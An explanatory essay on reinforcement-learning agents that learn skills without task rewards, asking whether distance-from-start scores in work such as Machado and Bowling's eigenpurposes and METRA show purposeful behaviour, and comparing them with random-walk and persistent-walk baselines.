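# Measuring purposeful behaviour in agents that discover skills without rewards

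## Skills without rewards, and what it means to act on purpose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is a program that controls something, such as a robot, a video-game character or a marker on a grid. It acts, observes the result and receives a number called the reward, which its designers have tied to the task they want done. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that lead to more reward.

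Some agents learn without a task reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained a simulated two-legged runner this way, and it learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Such an agent has no set task to be graded on, so researchers instead measure how far it gets from where it began, or how much of its environment it visits. Some researchers have interpreted high scores as signs of purpose. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, wrote that an agent which reached more distant states was "exhibiting intentionality in its behaviour". Whether the scores support that interpretation depends on how these agents work and on what "purpose" means.

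### A grid world, with and without reward

In *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) run many of their experiments in a four-room grid world. An example of such a world is an eleven-by-eleven grid with walls along the middle row and middle column. The walls leave four five-by-five rooms, with a doorway in the middle of the wall between each pair of neighbouring rooms.

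The square the agent occupies is the *state*. The agent has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. An action that would take it into a wall leaves it where it is. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The uniformly random policy gives every action a probability of one quarter in every state.

Now suppose the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and gets a reward of 1 in the top-right corner and 0 everywhere else. Its objective is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shortest routes take twenty moves. With γ = 0.9, arriving on the twentieth move adds 0.9¹⁹, about 0.135, to the sum, and arriving on the fortieth adds about 0.016. So the best policy takes a shortest route.

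Without the reward of 1, every policy scores zero, so crossing the floor is worth no more than pushing against a wall forever. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) describes this setting as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such an environment, without a reward function. The model still has states, actions, a distribution over starting states and a rule for how actions change the state. A *reward-free agent* is an agent that trains in an environment like this, even if it computes signals for itself.

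Learning skills without rewards is useful mostly because real tasks often resemble the four rooms. Until the agent first stumbles on the rewarded corner, it has no reward to learn from. An agent that already knows how to get around will find the corner much sooner. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent explore before anyone specifies a reward, and judge the result partly by how well it serves as a starting point for later tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues give another reason: it is hard to design a reward function that produces the intended behaviour, and in many settings a human has to supply the feedback.

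### Options, skills and intrinsic reward

Behaviour that lasts many steps is awkward to describe one move at a time, so Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined the *option* in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a multi-step action with three parts: a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. In the four rooms, "go to the top-right corner" is an option that can start on any other square and stops in the corner.

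Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an option is a closed-loop rule, meaning that the policy chooses each move based on the current state. If something knocks the agent one square to the left, the option chooses the next move for the new square, which a recorded sequence of moves could not do.

More recent work mostly uses the term *skill* for a behaviour selected by a label or vector z. The policy receives z along with the state and is written π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in state s under skill z. During training, the program draws a random z at the start of each episode and usually holds it fixed until the episode ends. Each of four labels might come to stand for a different room, or a continuous z of two numbers might give a direction of travel. A skill held fixed in this way needs no stopping rule of its own,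 because it ends when the episode does.

None of this can come from a constant zero. The agent needs some training signal, and it gets one by computing an *intrinsic reward* from its own experience. Machado and colleagues show one way to do it in the four rooms:

1. The agent wanders at random and estimates, for every pair of squares, how often it will visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits counting for less. This table is the successor representation.
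2. An eigenvector of the table assigns a number e(s) to every square. The numbers vary smoothly across the floor. For the eigenvector that matters here, the highest and the lowest fall in the top-right and bottom-left corners, the two squares farthest apart.
3. The intrinsic reward for moving from square s to square s′ is e(s′) − e(s). The agent learns a policy that maximises it, and the option stops where no further move can bring a positive total.

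Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the value of e at its end minus the value at its start. Stepping back and forth therefore earns no net reward, and the agent does best by going to the corner where e is highest. Reversing the sign of e gives an option that leads to the opposite corner.

Eysenbach and colleagues use a different signal. They train a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy to estimate from the state the probability q(z | s) that the agent is running skill z. The intrinsic reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is log 4, about 1.39, when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, and zero when it assigns all four the same probability. The agent therefore learns to visit states that reveal which skill it is running. In METRA, the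 agent learns a map of its states and earns reward for moving across that map in the direction z.

An agent that learns "without rewards" learns without *task* rewards, so the phrase can easily mislead. *Diversity is All You Need* is subtitled "Learning Skills without a Reward Function", but its method replaces the task reward with a "pseudo-reward" and then runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) applies "reward-free" to any exploration method that ignores rewards from the environment, which includes exploration driven by curiosity as well as random movement.

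The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is not sharp. Chentanez and colleagues point out that an animal's source of reward is inside its head, in processes that monitor both the body and the outside world. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argue that no clear-cut feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals and that the two lie along a continuum. The four rooms example partly supports this view. An agent that climbs e(s) to the top-right corner behaves just like one whose designer put a reward there, but no designer picked that corner. It was determined by the layout of the walls and a formula, although a designer did pick the formula.

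### Five things "on purpose" might mean

Two agents start in the bottom-left corner with twenty moves each. The first is untrained and picks every move uniformly at random. Most of its steps undo earlier ones or run into a wall, and on average it finishes three or four squares from where it started. Its chance of finishing in the opposite corner is less than one in five million. The second agent has learned the corner option and reaches that corner on its twentieth move every time.

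The end point alone can't justify saying that the second agent went there on purpose and the first did not. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a paper on what it takes for a system to count as an agent, observes that any system with outputs can be understood as if it had a goal, and gives the example of a rock with the "goal" of rolling down a hill.

A rolling rock also ends up far from where it started. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes that deciding whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed requires some additional principle.

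Part of the difficulty is that "it went there on purpose" can stand for several claims, and evidence for a weak one may be no evidence at all for a strong one. Here are five, roughly in order of strength, each with an example from the four rooms:

1. The agent beats uniformly random actions. (It finishes twenty moves' distance from its corner, where a random agent averages three or four.)
2. It beats an aimless agent that merely holds its course. (It gets through two doorways, where an agent that keeps pressing "up" stops at the first wall.)
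3. Its chosen skill decides where it ends up, which is *control*. (Under one label it finishes in the top-left room and under another in the top-right, run after run.)
4. It adjusts so as to reach the same outcome when circumstances change, which is *goal pursuit*. (Someone blocks a doorway, and the agent goes round through the other rooms and still arrives.)
5. An internal representation of the outcome causes the behaviour, which is *intention* in the strong sense. (Something inside the agent stands for the top-right corner, and changing it to stand for the top-left sends the agent there instead.)

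The later sections take up the measures in turn and ask which of these claims each one can support.

The second claim is needed because persistence, the tendency to keep doing the same thing whatever the result, is so easy to produce. Amin and colleagues describe an exploration method, εz-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random and repeats it for a random number of steps. This requires no learning and no destination. In the four rooms it gains little, since a wall stops the agent after four squares. Without the inner walls, an agent that happened to pick "up" and kept repeating it would cross the whole floor, so the distance an agent covers has to be judged against the layout.

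Control is different from distance. A skill that keeps the agent on its starting square every time is perfectly controlled but scores zero for distance. If distance is the score, an agent can therefore satisfy the third claim on the list while failing the first two.

Goal pursuit is easy to confuse with consistent behaviour. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) took a METRA agent that had always started from the same point and moved its starting point at test time. The same skill vector z no longer produced consistent paths. They reasonably read this as brittleness, because they want a skill such as "walk forward" to work anywhere. But an agent heading for a particular place would also take a different path from a different start. To tell whether an agent pursues an outcome, one has to choose a candidate outcome first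 and then check whether the agent still reaches it from a new start.

The fifth claim concerns causes inside the agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) separates behavioural probes of goal-directedness from mechanistic ones, which examine a model's internal states. It also describes a family of accounts whose core idea is that a goal is what causes the behaviour associated with having it. Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent has a goal in this sense. A lookup table with the right move for every square and every arrangement of blocked doorways would pass any behavioural test of goal pursuit in the four rooms, even if no entry represented the corner. Philosophers disagree about whether intention requires more than a representation that causes behaviour.

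*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence about causes. The researchers left thirteen AI coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with encouragement to be curious but no task or reward. One agent announced that it would hop around a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground, and then did so. These agents are not reward-free in the sense above, since they run on a language model trained long beforehand, and a stated goal could in principle describe behaviour without causing it. But the agents also kept written notes, and when the researchers deleted the entries that described a technique, the agents got worse at the task that needed it. The notes therefore affected what the agents did, but the deleted entries described a method, and the fifth claim requires a represented outcome to have this kind of effect.

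## Distance from the start state

Machado and Bowling inferred intentionality because their agent reached states further from where it started. They define purpose less strictly than intentionality, as the ability to "commit to a behaviour for an extended period of time", so an agent that kept pressing "right" for an hour would qualify as purposeful. The conclusions we can draw from these distances depend on how the agent reached those states, so this section describes the algorithm first.

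### From changes to purposes

The agent perceives each state s as a list of features φ(s), each of them 0 or 1. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The agent acts at random for a fixed number of steps. After each step it stores the difference φ(s′) − φ(s), which has a 1 for every feature that switched on, a −1 for every feature that switched off and a 0 for the rest.
2. It applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, to the table of stored differences. This yields a set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a number for how much of the recorded change lies along it. Features that tend to change together end up in the same direction. The agent drops directions whose number falls below a noise threshold.
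3. It treats each remaining direction e as a purpose, which Machado and Bowling call an *eigenpurpose*. The intrinsic reward for a move is e · (φ(s′) − φ(s)): multiply the change in each feature by that feature's weight in e, and add up the results. The decomposition leaves the sign of e arbitrary, so the agent learns one policy that maximises this reward and another that maximises its negative.
4. It turns each policy into an option. As in the four rooms, the option stops where no action can bring a positive total, and it can start anywhere else.
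5. It adds the options to its set of actions and goes back to the first step, now choosing at random among single moves and options.

Machado and Bowling illustrate the second step with an agent that walks out of a building by a rare accident. The light, temperature and ground all change at once, and the decomposition merges these changes into a single direction that represents being outside. Once the agent has an option for leaving the building, it can leave again with a single decision. From outside, it can encounter further rare changes by chance and build options for those too.

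The reward in the third step generalises the one in the four-room example, where the agent earned e(s′) − e(s). Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) point out in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that the two rewards are the same when every state has its own feature.

Machado and Bowling also prove that every option has at least one state where it stops, provided that the environment has finitely many states and the discount factor γ is below 1. Think of w(s) = e · φ(s) as the height of state s, so that the reward for a move is the change in height. Let v(s) be the expected discounted total that the agent collects from s onwards, and let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be its expected height after one, two and three steps. Then

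v(s) + w(s) = (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …).

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an average of heights and can't exceed the greatest height. At the highest state, w(s) equals that maximum, so v(s) is zero or negative. The option stops there because the agent has nothing more to gain.

The theorem guarantees that an option has at least one stopping state, but not that it heads for a particular one. An option may have a great many stopping states, as in the experiment.

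### The ring experiment

The environment is a ring of 4,096 states, numbered from −2048 to 2047. The agent starts at 0, moves one state left or right at each step, and receives no rewards. Each state has twelve features, which are the binary digits of its number in two's complement, the usual way to store negative numbers on computers. State 0 is twelve zeros and state −1 is twelve ones.

Machado and Bowling describe the resulting options as being of the type "flip the i-th bit". One such option has the purpose of switching on the bit worth 64. That bit is on in half of the states, so the option has 2,048 stopping states. From state 32, the nearest is 64, and the option takes the agent thirty-two steps to the right. From state 0, the nearest is −1, and the option takes the agent one step to the left. The same purpose can therefore produce a long walk or a single step, in either direction,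 depending on where the agent starts.

Each run had six rounds of 1,000 steps. In round 0 the agent had only its two single moves, and in each later round it also had the options from earlier rounds. Machado and Bowling set the noise threshold to 1 and γ to 0.99. They computed the policies with 100 passes of value iteration, which uses the environment's transition rules rather than trial and error. The figures are averages over 30 runs, with standard deviations for the distance in brackets.

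| Round | Options discovered | Average option length (steps) | Farthest distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 29.3 (18.2) |
| 1 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 168.7 (222.5) |
| 2 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 240.1 (287.3) |
| 3 | 8.5 | 21.6 | 269.9 (311.5) |
| 4 | 9.2 | 25.5 | 287.1 (436.9) |
| 5 | 9.5 | 27.8 | 298.9 (320.8) |

The average in round 5 is about ten times the average in round 0. With 30 runs, the standard error of the round 5 average is about 59, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 270. The evidence for a steady climb from round 1 to round 5 is much weaker. If we treat the rounds as independent, the difference of 130 between rounds 1 and 5 is less than two standard errors, and the last three averages are too close together to rank. More than half of the total gain came in the first round with options.

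From round 1 on, the standard deviations are larger than the averages. Distances can't be negative, so some runs must have gone very far while many others stayed well below the average. The agent reaches states further from the start on average, but a single run may look quite different.

In a second version, Machado and Bowling hid the last three digits, so that eight neighbouring states looked identical to the agent. It found fewer options, 3.5 in the first round and 6.8 in the fifth, but they lasted longer, with the average length rising from 20.4 to 37.7 steps. Machado and Bowling report the same overall pattern as with all twelve digits, so the effect doesn't depend on the agent being able to tell every state from its neighbours.

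If purpose means commitment to a behaviour, average option length is more direct evidence than distance from the start state, because it measures how long the agent commits. The distance results from these longer commitments, but it also depends on how successive options combine, so two long options in opposite directions cancel out. Neither measure gives a reason to think the agent was trying to get anywhere, which a claim of intentionality would need.

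In 2017, Machado and colleagues applied the method to Atari games and reported options that "clearly demonstrate intent". In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, different options kept the chicken at different heights on the screen, and one scored 28 points although the agent had never trained on the score. This is stronger evidence of purpose than distance alone, because a particular lane is a more plausible goal than "far away". But they looked through 1,024 options per game, so a few could easily have looked purposeful by chance. The agent also chose each action by using the game emulator to look one step ahead and taking the action with the highest immediate intrinsic reward, so what looked like a plan to reach a lane involved no planning beyond the next step.

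### What counts as far

"Distance from start" leaves open when to measure, from which start, and in what units. Each choice can change which agent comes out ahead.

Suppose an agent in the four rooms walks from its corner to the opposite corner and back, which takes forty moves. Its farthest distance is 20, its average distance is 10 and its final distance is 0. Machado and Bowling report the farthest distance. This never falls during a run, so an agent that reaches a distant state by chance and then returns gets full credit. The final distance would penalise that agent, but it would also penalise one that visited the far corner deliberately and returned. All three measures depend on the number of steps, so a distance is hard to interpret without the step count.

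On the ring, Machado and Bowling measure distance from the state in which the agent began the current round. An agent that went 300 states to the right in one round and 300 back in the next would score 300 both times, even though it ended where it started. If distance were always measured from state 0, it would be zero at the end of the second round.

Machado and colleagues (2017) introduced a measure that doesn't depend on a particular start state. *Diffusion time* is the expected number of steps that an agent choosing at random among its moves and options needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Lower is better. In three small grid environments, including the four rooms, the first few options made diffusion time worse, and only a larger set brought it below that of an agent with only single moves. An option that runs for dozens of steps can undo dozens of single moves, so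 an agent with few options keeps returning to the same places. Options that lead only to doorways also made the four rooms slower to explore. Options can therefore carry an agent far from one start state while making most of the environment harder to reach.

The unit of distance matters most when there are walls. If the rows and columns of the four-room grid are numbered from 1 to 11, the walls lie on row 6 and column 6. An agent at (5, 5) is in the inner corner of the bottom-left room. The square (7, 7), diagonally across the point where the walls meet, is only 2.8 squares away in a straight line, but the agent needs twelve moves to reach it, through two doorways. The outer corner of the agent's own room, (1, 1), is 5.7 squares away in a straight line and takes eight moves. That corner is therefore twice as far away as (7, 7) by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but only two-thirds as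 far by number of moves.

The *graph distance* is the number of squares along the shortest open path. On this grid it equals the temporal distance, the minimum number of environment steps from one state to the other, because every link takes one step and works in both directions. If a slope takes one step to slide down and fifty to climb, the temporal distance depends on the direction, which an undirected graph cannot represent.

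A distance between features can be even worse, because it can place a neighbouring state farther away than the most distant one. On the ring, one step from 0 to −1 flips all twelve digits, while −2048, the state farthest from 0 at half the ring away, differs from 0 in only one digit.

Distance from the start state also depends on which variables the state includes. A robot's state includes its joint angles as well as its location, so bending a leg can increase the distance even if the robot stays in place. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, describe the opposite problem in a simulated humanoid whose state records posture relative to its own body. After a full stride, its pose is almost the same as before, so the measured distance is close to zero however far it has walked. They considered adding global coordinates or a clock to the state, but found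 that the added variables then dominated what the agent learned. Any measure that compares only the first and last states also gives scores close to zero for punching and walking in place, even though both are organised behaviours.

### Training an agent to go far

Machado and Bowling rewarded changes in features and then measured distance on the ring. Later methods build distance into the reward. They respond to a fault in methods based on mutual information, which reward an agent for visiting states that reveal which skill it is running. Small differences between states reveal the skill as well as large ones do. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) shows the result on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When trained with a continuous skill vector in the manner of Eysenbach and colleagues, the robot learned to hold various postures on the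 spot. Researchers could make it travel by letting the discriminator see only its x and y coordinates, but this required them to decide in advance that location was what mattered.

Their remedy, LSD, starts from a mutual-information objective that asks the agent's displacement on a learned map to match the skill vector z. The map is a neural network φ that assigns each state a point in a space with as many dimensions as z. Write Δ for φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the displacement from the first state of an episode to the last. The objective is to maximise −½‖z − Δ‖², which expands to

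Δ · z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The first term rewards movement in the direction z. The second holds the displacement down, and the third doesn't depend on what the agent does. LSD keeps only the first term. On its own, that term would be useless, because the network could simply inflate the map without the robot moving at all. So LSD adds a constraint: for any two states x and y,

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

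The map can shrink distances but not stretch them, so the agent can only get a large displacement on the map by making a large displacement in the actual state space. The total also splits into a reward for every step, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, as it did in the four rooms.

On Ant, LSD learned skills that move the robot far across the floor in nearly every direction. The distance covers the whole state, so changes other than travel also count. When given sixteen separate skill labels instead of a continuous vector, LSD learned five ways of moving, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

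A label is usually encoded as a list with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. With that encoding, the agent could go to the same distant state whatever the label and still collect a high average reward, as long as one of the map's coordinates increased towards that state. It could then have an excellent distance score but only one behaviour. LSD fixes this by shifting the codes so that they average to zero, which means that moving in the same direction for every label earns nothing on average.

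Euclidean distance treats all state variables alike, even though some are much harder to control than others. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) replaces it with a learned distance that gives more weight to variables that are hard to control, such as an object's position, and less to easy ones, such as joint angles. Euclidean distance is nearly meaningless for camera images, because a small change in lighting may alter every pixel, while a step across a plain floor alters hardly any.

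METRA uses temporal distance instead. It keeps the per-step reward of LSD,

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

and changes the constraint to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of states one step apart.

This local rule limits the distance between any two states on the map. If the shortest route from u to v takes k steps, and each step covers at most one unit on the map, then u and v are at most k units apart there. Park and colleagues prove that the one-step rule and this general bound are equivalent, so the agent never has to compute a shortest route. During training, it runs episodes with random skill vectors, adjusts φ to increase the reward while a penalty discourages steps longer than one unit on the map, and improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

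*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) writes the three methods as one objective with a choice of distance: Euclidean for LSD, controllability-aware for its successor and temporal for METRA. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still uses this form. It keeps METRA's reward and one-step limit but changes the kind of map, and it describes temporal distance as an expected number of steps rather than a minimum.

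The designer still influences what counts as travel when distance is temporal. When Park and colleagues trained METRA from camera images, they gave the floor a colour gradient so that the robot could infer its location from what it saw. If the floor had looked the same everywhere, two distant locations could have produced the same image, and the map could not have separated them.

### The same reward, seven years apart

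Written side by side, the rewards are hard to tell apart:

- 2016: e · (φ(s′) − φ(s))
- METRA: (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The 2016 method and METRA both multiply a change in features by a direction. The 2016 method used fixed features and extracted the directions from the agent's own random behaviour, whereas METRA learns the features and draws the directions at random. Later work building on the 2016 method also learns the features. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the reward in that line of work as f(s′) − f(s), where a neural network estimates f from how states connect to one another.

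Both lines are also connected to principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The eigenpurposes are the principal components of the recorded feature changes. Park and colleagues prove that a simplified METRA, with a linear map and a squared objective, performs principal component analysis under temporal distance. They suspected a deeper link between METRA and the older options but found no formal one.

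METRA adds a limit on the reward for each step, which turns a reward for change into a reward for distance. On the ring, an eigenpurpose that weighted all twelve digits equally would give a reward of about 3.5 for the single step from 0 to −1. Under METRA's constraint, the reward for a step can't exceed the length of z, so a large total requires many steps that keep going somewhere new.

METRA's map can't overstate the number of steps between two states, but it can understate it, and it has to wherever a trip takes longer one way than the other. Suppose the agent can drop from a ledge to the ground in one step but needs fifty steps to climb back. Distance on the map is the same in both directions, so the drop limits it to 1, and the agent earns at most 1 for the fifty-step climb. Even if climbing back were impossible, the map would still put the ground and the ledge within one unit of each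 other. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it matters little in their test environments, where most movements are about as easy to reverse as to make.

The alternative is a *quasimetric*, a distance that can differ between the two directions. It assigns zero to the distance from a state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, which makes a detour at least as long as the direct route. A simple example for positions on a line is max(0, y − x), which makes the distance from x to y equal to y − x when moving up and zero when moving down. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) names symmetry as a limitation of earlier methods and learns the fewest-steps distance with several quasimetrics. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) likewise builds the triangle inequality into its network without requiring symmetry.

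*Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) measures the distance between rooms in a maze as the mean of the steps there and the steps back. This hides any difference between the two directions. For the ledge, the mean is 25.5 steps, which is too high for one direction and too low for the other.

A learned map also needs checking against the environment before its distances are used. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that earlier researchers used straight-line distance on one widely used kind of map, built from the connections between states, to judge how easily one state can be reached from another. That distance is not a reliable guide. When an agent's own map shows that it has travelled far, it is safer to count the environment steps.

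### When the score is also the target

For METRA, take a skill vector z of length 1 and add up the rewards over an episode, without discounting. The intermediate terms cancel, and

total reward = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z ≤ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖ ≤ temporal distance from s₀ to s_T.

If the map respects its constraint, the total reward can never exceed the final distance from the start, so an agent that collects a total of 500 must finish at least 500 steps away. The same bound holds for LSD, but with Euclidean distance instead of steps. The LSD paper states that the method was designed to prefer skills with larger travelled distances, and reports that its continuous skills mostly "move as far as possible".

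When an agent whose training objective rewards distance ends up far from its start state, this shows that the optimisation worked. Treating the distance as evidence of purpose as well would be circular, because the researchers built the preference for distance into the objective.

Suppose a METRA agent starts at state 0 on the 2016 ring, with 1,000 steps and a skill that is either +1 or −1. A map that satisfies the constraint could rise from 0 at the start to 1,024 a quarter of the way round to the right, fall to −1,024 a quarter of the way round to the left, and return to 0 on the far side. The best policy is then to move right on every step for +1 and left on every step for −1. The agent would finish 1,000 states from the start, more than three times the average in Machado and Bowling's last round. It would have learned only to repeat one of two actions, depending on its skill, yet by their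 2016 reasoning it ought to show more intentionality than their agent.

Distance is still useful for judging the learning algorithm, because it shows when training has failed, as it often does. Ant stayed in place when trained with a mutual-information objective but travelled when trained with LSD. LSD failed to produce locomotion from camera images, where METRA succeeded. Moving a body with many joints a long way requires coordination that random actions don't supply, so a large distance can be good evidence of competence, but it can't show that the behaviour is purposeful.

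When an agent is trained to go far, its distance from the start state shows only that it learned to do what was rewarded. The same distance can result from learning to get away from the start, to reach a certain place, or to repeat a movement that happened to work in training. It may be reasonable to say that the agent's purpose is to go far, as a chess program's purpose is to win, but we would be inferring that purpose from the reward function, and could do so before the agent took a step.

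METRA may not fundamentally be a distance method, but an agent must still finish far from the start to collect a lot of its reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) mentions an analysis by Zheng and colleagues that examines METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning and connects the way it learns its map to contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. That analysis may well explain better why METRA works, but the chain of inequalities above still holds.

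The original ring experiment is less circular as evidence than the later experiments. It rewarded changes in binary digits, which are a poor guide to distance on the ring, so the agent could have kept flipping digits back and forth around state 0 without travelling far. It went ten times as far with options as with single moves, which is a real finding, though not an entirely independent one, since Machado and Bowling designed the options to move the agent farther through the state space. The result shows that the agent travels farther than one making uniformly random single moves, but so would an agent with no destination that held its course for longer stretches.

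## How far chance and persistence carry an agent

An agent's distance from the start state is evidence of purpose only if an aimless agent would have ended up closer to the start in the same environment after the same number of steps. Useful baselines are an agent that picks every move at random and an agent that picks a random direction and keeps to it for a while.

### A random walk on a line

An agent that picks every move at random follows a *simple random walk*. Suppose it starts at 0 on an endless line of states and moves one state left or right with equal probability at each step. Its position after n steps is the sum of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The sum averages 0 because left and right are equally likely, so we use its square to measure how far the agent gets from its start. When we expand the square, each number times itself gives 1, and the products of different numbers average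 0 because each is +1 as often as −1. The mean squared position is therefore n, which matches the variance that *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008) gives for this walk. Its square root, √n, is the *typical displacement*, about 32 states after 1,000 steps.

The farthest distance an agent reaches is larger. *Finite time and asymptotic behaviour of the maximal excursion*, by Bidaux, Chave and Vočka, gives its average after n steps as √(πn/2) − ½, plus terms that vanish as n grows. After 1,000 steps, the average is about 39 states. The paper's formula for the mean square implies a standard deviation of 16, and roughly one run in nine gets at least 60 states away.

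For state coverage, *Number of distinct sites visited by a subdiffusive random walker* (Yuste, Klafter and Lindenberg, 2007) lists the average number of distinct states that a random walk visits on lines and grids. The table gives the leading term of each formula, along with the distances.

| Score of a simple random walk | Formula | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Typical displacement on a line | √n | 32 |
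| Average final distance on a line | √(2n/π) | 25 |
| Average farthest distance on a line | √(πn/2) − ½ | 39 |
| Distinct states on a line | √(8n/π) | 50 |
| Distinct cells on a square grid | πn/ln(8n) | 350 |
| Distinct cells on a cubic grid | 0.66n | 660 |

An aimless agent's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs four times as many steps to get twice as far. Coverage depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On a line the agent mostly retraces its own path, but on a cubic grid about two steps in three take it to a new cell. If researchers count cells over many state variables, even an aimless agent will score well.

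These formulas are approximations for long walks. For the square grid, the next correction term raises 350 to about 366. *Full distribution of the number of distinct sites visited* (2025) gives the simpler πn/ln n, which is equally correct in the limit but yields 455 at 1,000 steps. The formulas also assume unlimited open space. The four-room grid has only 104 open squares, so no agent can visit 350 of them. In a bounded environment, simulating the random agent is better than using a formula.

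On a line, longer runs do not make the scores more consistent. *Full distribution of the number of distinct sites visited* gives a variance that grows in proportion to n, so the standard deviation grows as fast as the average. A reliable average requires repeating the run many times.

### Holding a course

If the agent picks left or right at random and keeps going that way for exactly L steps before picking again, it makes n/L independent runs in n steps. Each run contributes L² to the mean squared position, for a total of nL, so the typical displacement is √(nL). With runs of 10 steps, an agent with no destination typically finishes 100 states away after 1,000 steps, compared with 32 if it picks a direction at every step.

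If the run lengths vary, the agent gets farther still. Suppose that after every step the agent makes a fresh choice with probability 1/L. Its runs then last L steps on average, and their lengths follow a *geometric* distribution, with many short runs and a few long ones. Codling and colleagues give the mean squared displacement of a persistent walk, for large n, as

n(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one step and the next. Here ρ is 1 − 1/L, because the agent repeats its last move unless it makes a fresh choice, and a fresh choice is as likely to go either way. Substituting this gives n(2L − 1), and a typical displacement of √(n(2L − 1)). For L = 10 that is 138 states. L is the time between choices, not between turns: half of the fresh choices go the same way as before, so the agent reverses only about every 2L steps.

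Both results follow from the general rule that the mean squared displacement is n times the average *squared* run length, divided by the average run length. A run of 19 steps and a run of 1 step have the same average length as two runs of 10, but they add 362 to the mean squared displacement instead of 200. A few long runs can therefore carry an agent far even if its average run is short.

### The ring experiment against a persistent walk

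In the ring experiment, the options lasted 12 to 28 steps on average, so persistence alone should have taken the agent much farther than the 39 states of a simple random walk. Machado and Bowling did not compare their agent with a persistent walk, but the comparison can be made from the option lengths they published. The table below is a new calculation that treats each option as a run in a random direction and multiplies the typical displacement by √(π/2), as in the formula for the farthest distance.

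| Round | Average option length (L) | Predicted farthest distance, fixed runs | Predicted farthest distance, geometric runs | Reported farthest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 138 | 191 | 168.7 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 174 | 242 | 240.1 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 184 | 257 | 269.9 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 200 | 280 | 287.1 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 209 | 293 | 298.9 |

With geometric runs, the predictions fall within 23 states of the reported averages in every round. They also reproduce the large jump in round 1 and the small gains afterwards. An agent that chose its direction by coin toss and kept it for as long as the options lasted would have done about as well.

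The reported averages are too noisy to support such a close match, with standard errors of about 41 to 80 states. The geometric formula also overshoots a little when runs are long. A more exact calculation subtracts L − ½, which lowers the predictions to 179 for round 1 and 266 for round 5, still within one standard error of the reported averages. The fixed-run predictions are up to about one and a half standard errors too low, so the data don't rule them out either.

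The real agent also sometimes chose single moves, because it picked uniformly among moves and options. This barely changes the prediction, since single moves take up few of the steps. If the agent chose among two single moves and the reported number of options, the geometric prediction falls from 191 to 188 in round 1 and from 293 to 292 in round 5.

Treating options as coin tosses is the weakest assumption, because an option's direction depends on the agent's state. For example, the option that switches on the digit worth 64 takes the agent from state 0 to −1, and its opposite takes the agent back to 0. An agent could get stuck between opposing options, or take a series of options that all lead the same way.

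The reported spreads suggest that something like this happened. The farthest distance of a persistent walk has a standard deviation of about 0.4 times its average, which would be 78 states in round 1 and 119 in round 5, but Machado and Bowling report 222.5 and 320.8. In round 4 they report 436.9, close to the maximum of about 460 for thirty distances between 0 and 1,000 with an average of 287.1. If the figure is correct, most runs in that round hardly left the start and nearly three in ten went almost as far as 1,000 steps allow. Those long runs would far exceed the coin-toss baseline, but options that all happened to lead the same way would produce them too, without any aim, and we can't tell from averages over 30 runs which explanation is right.

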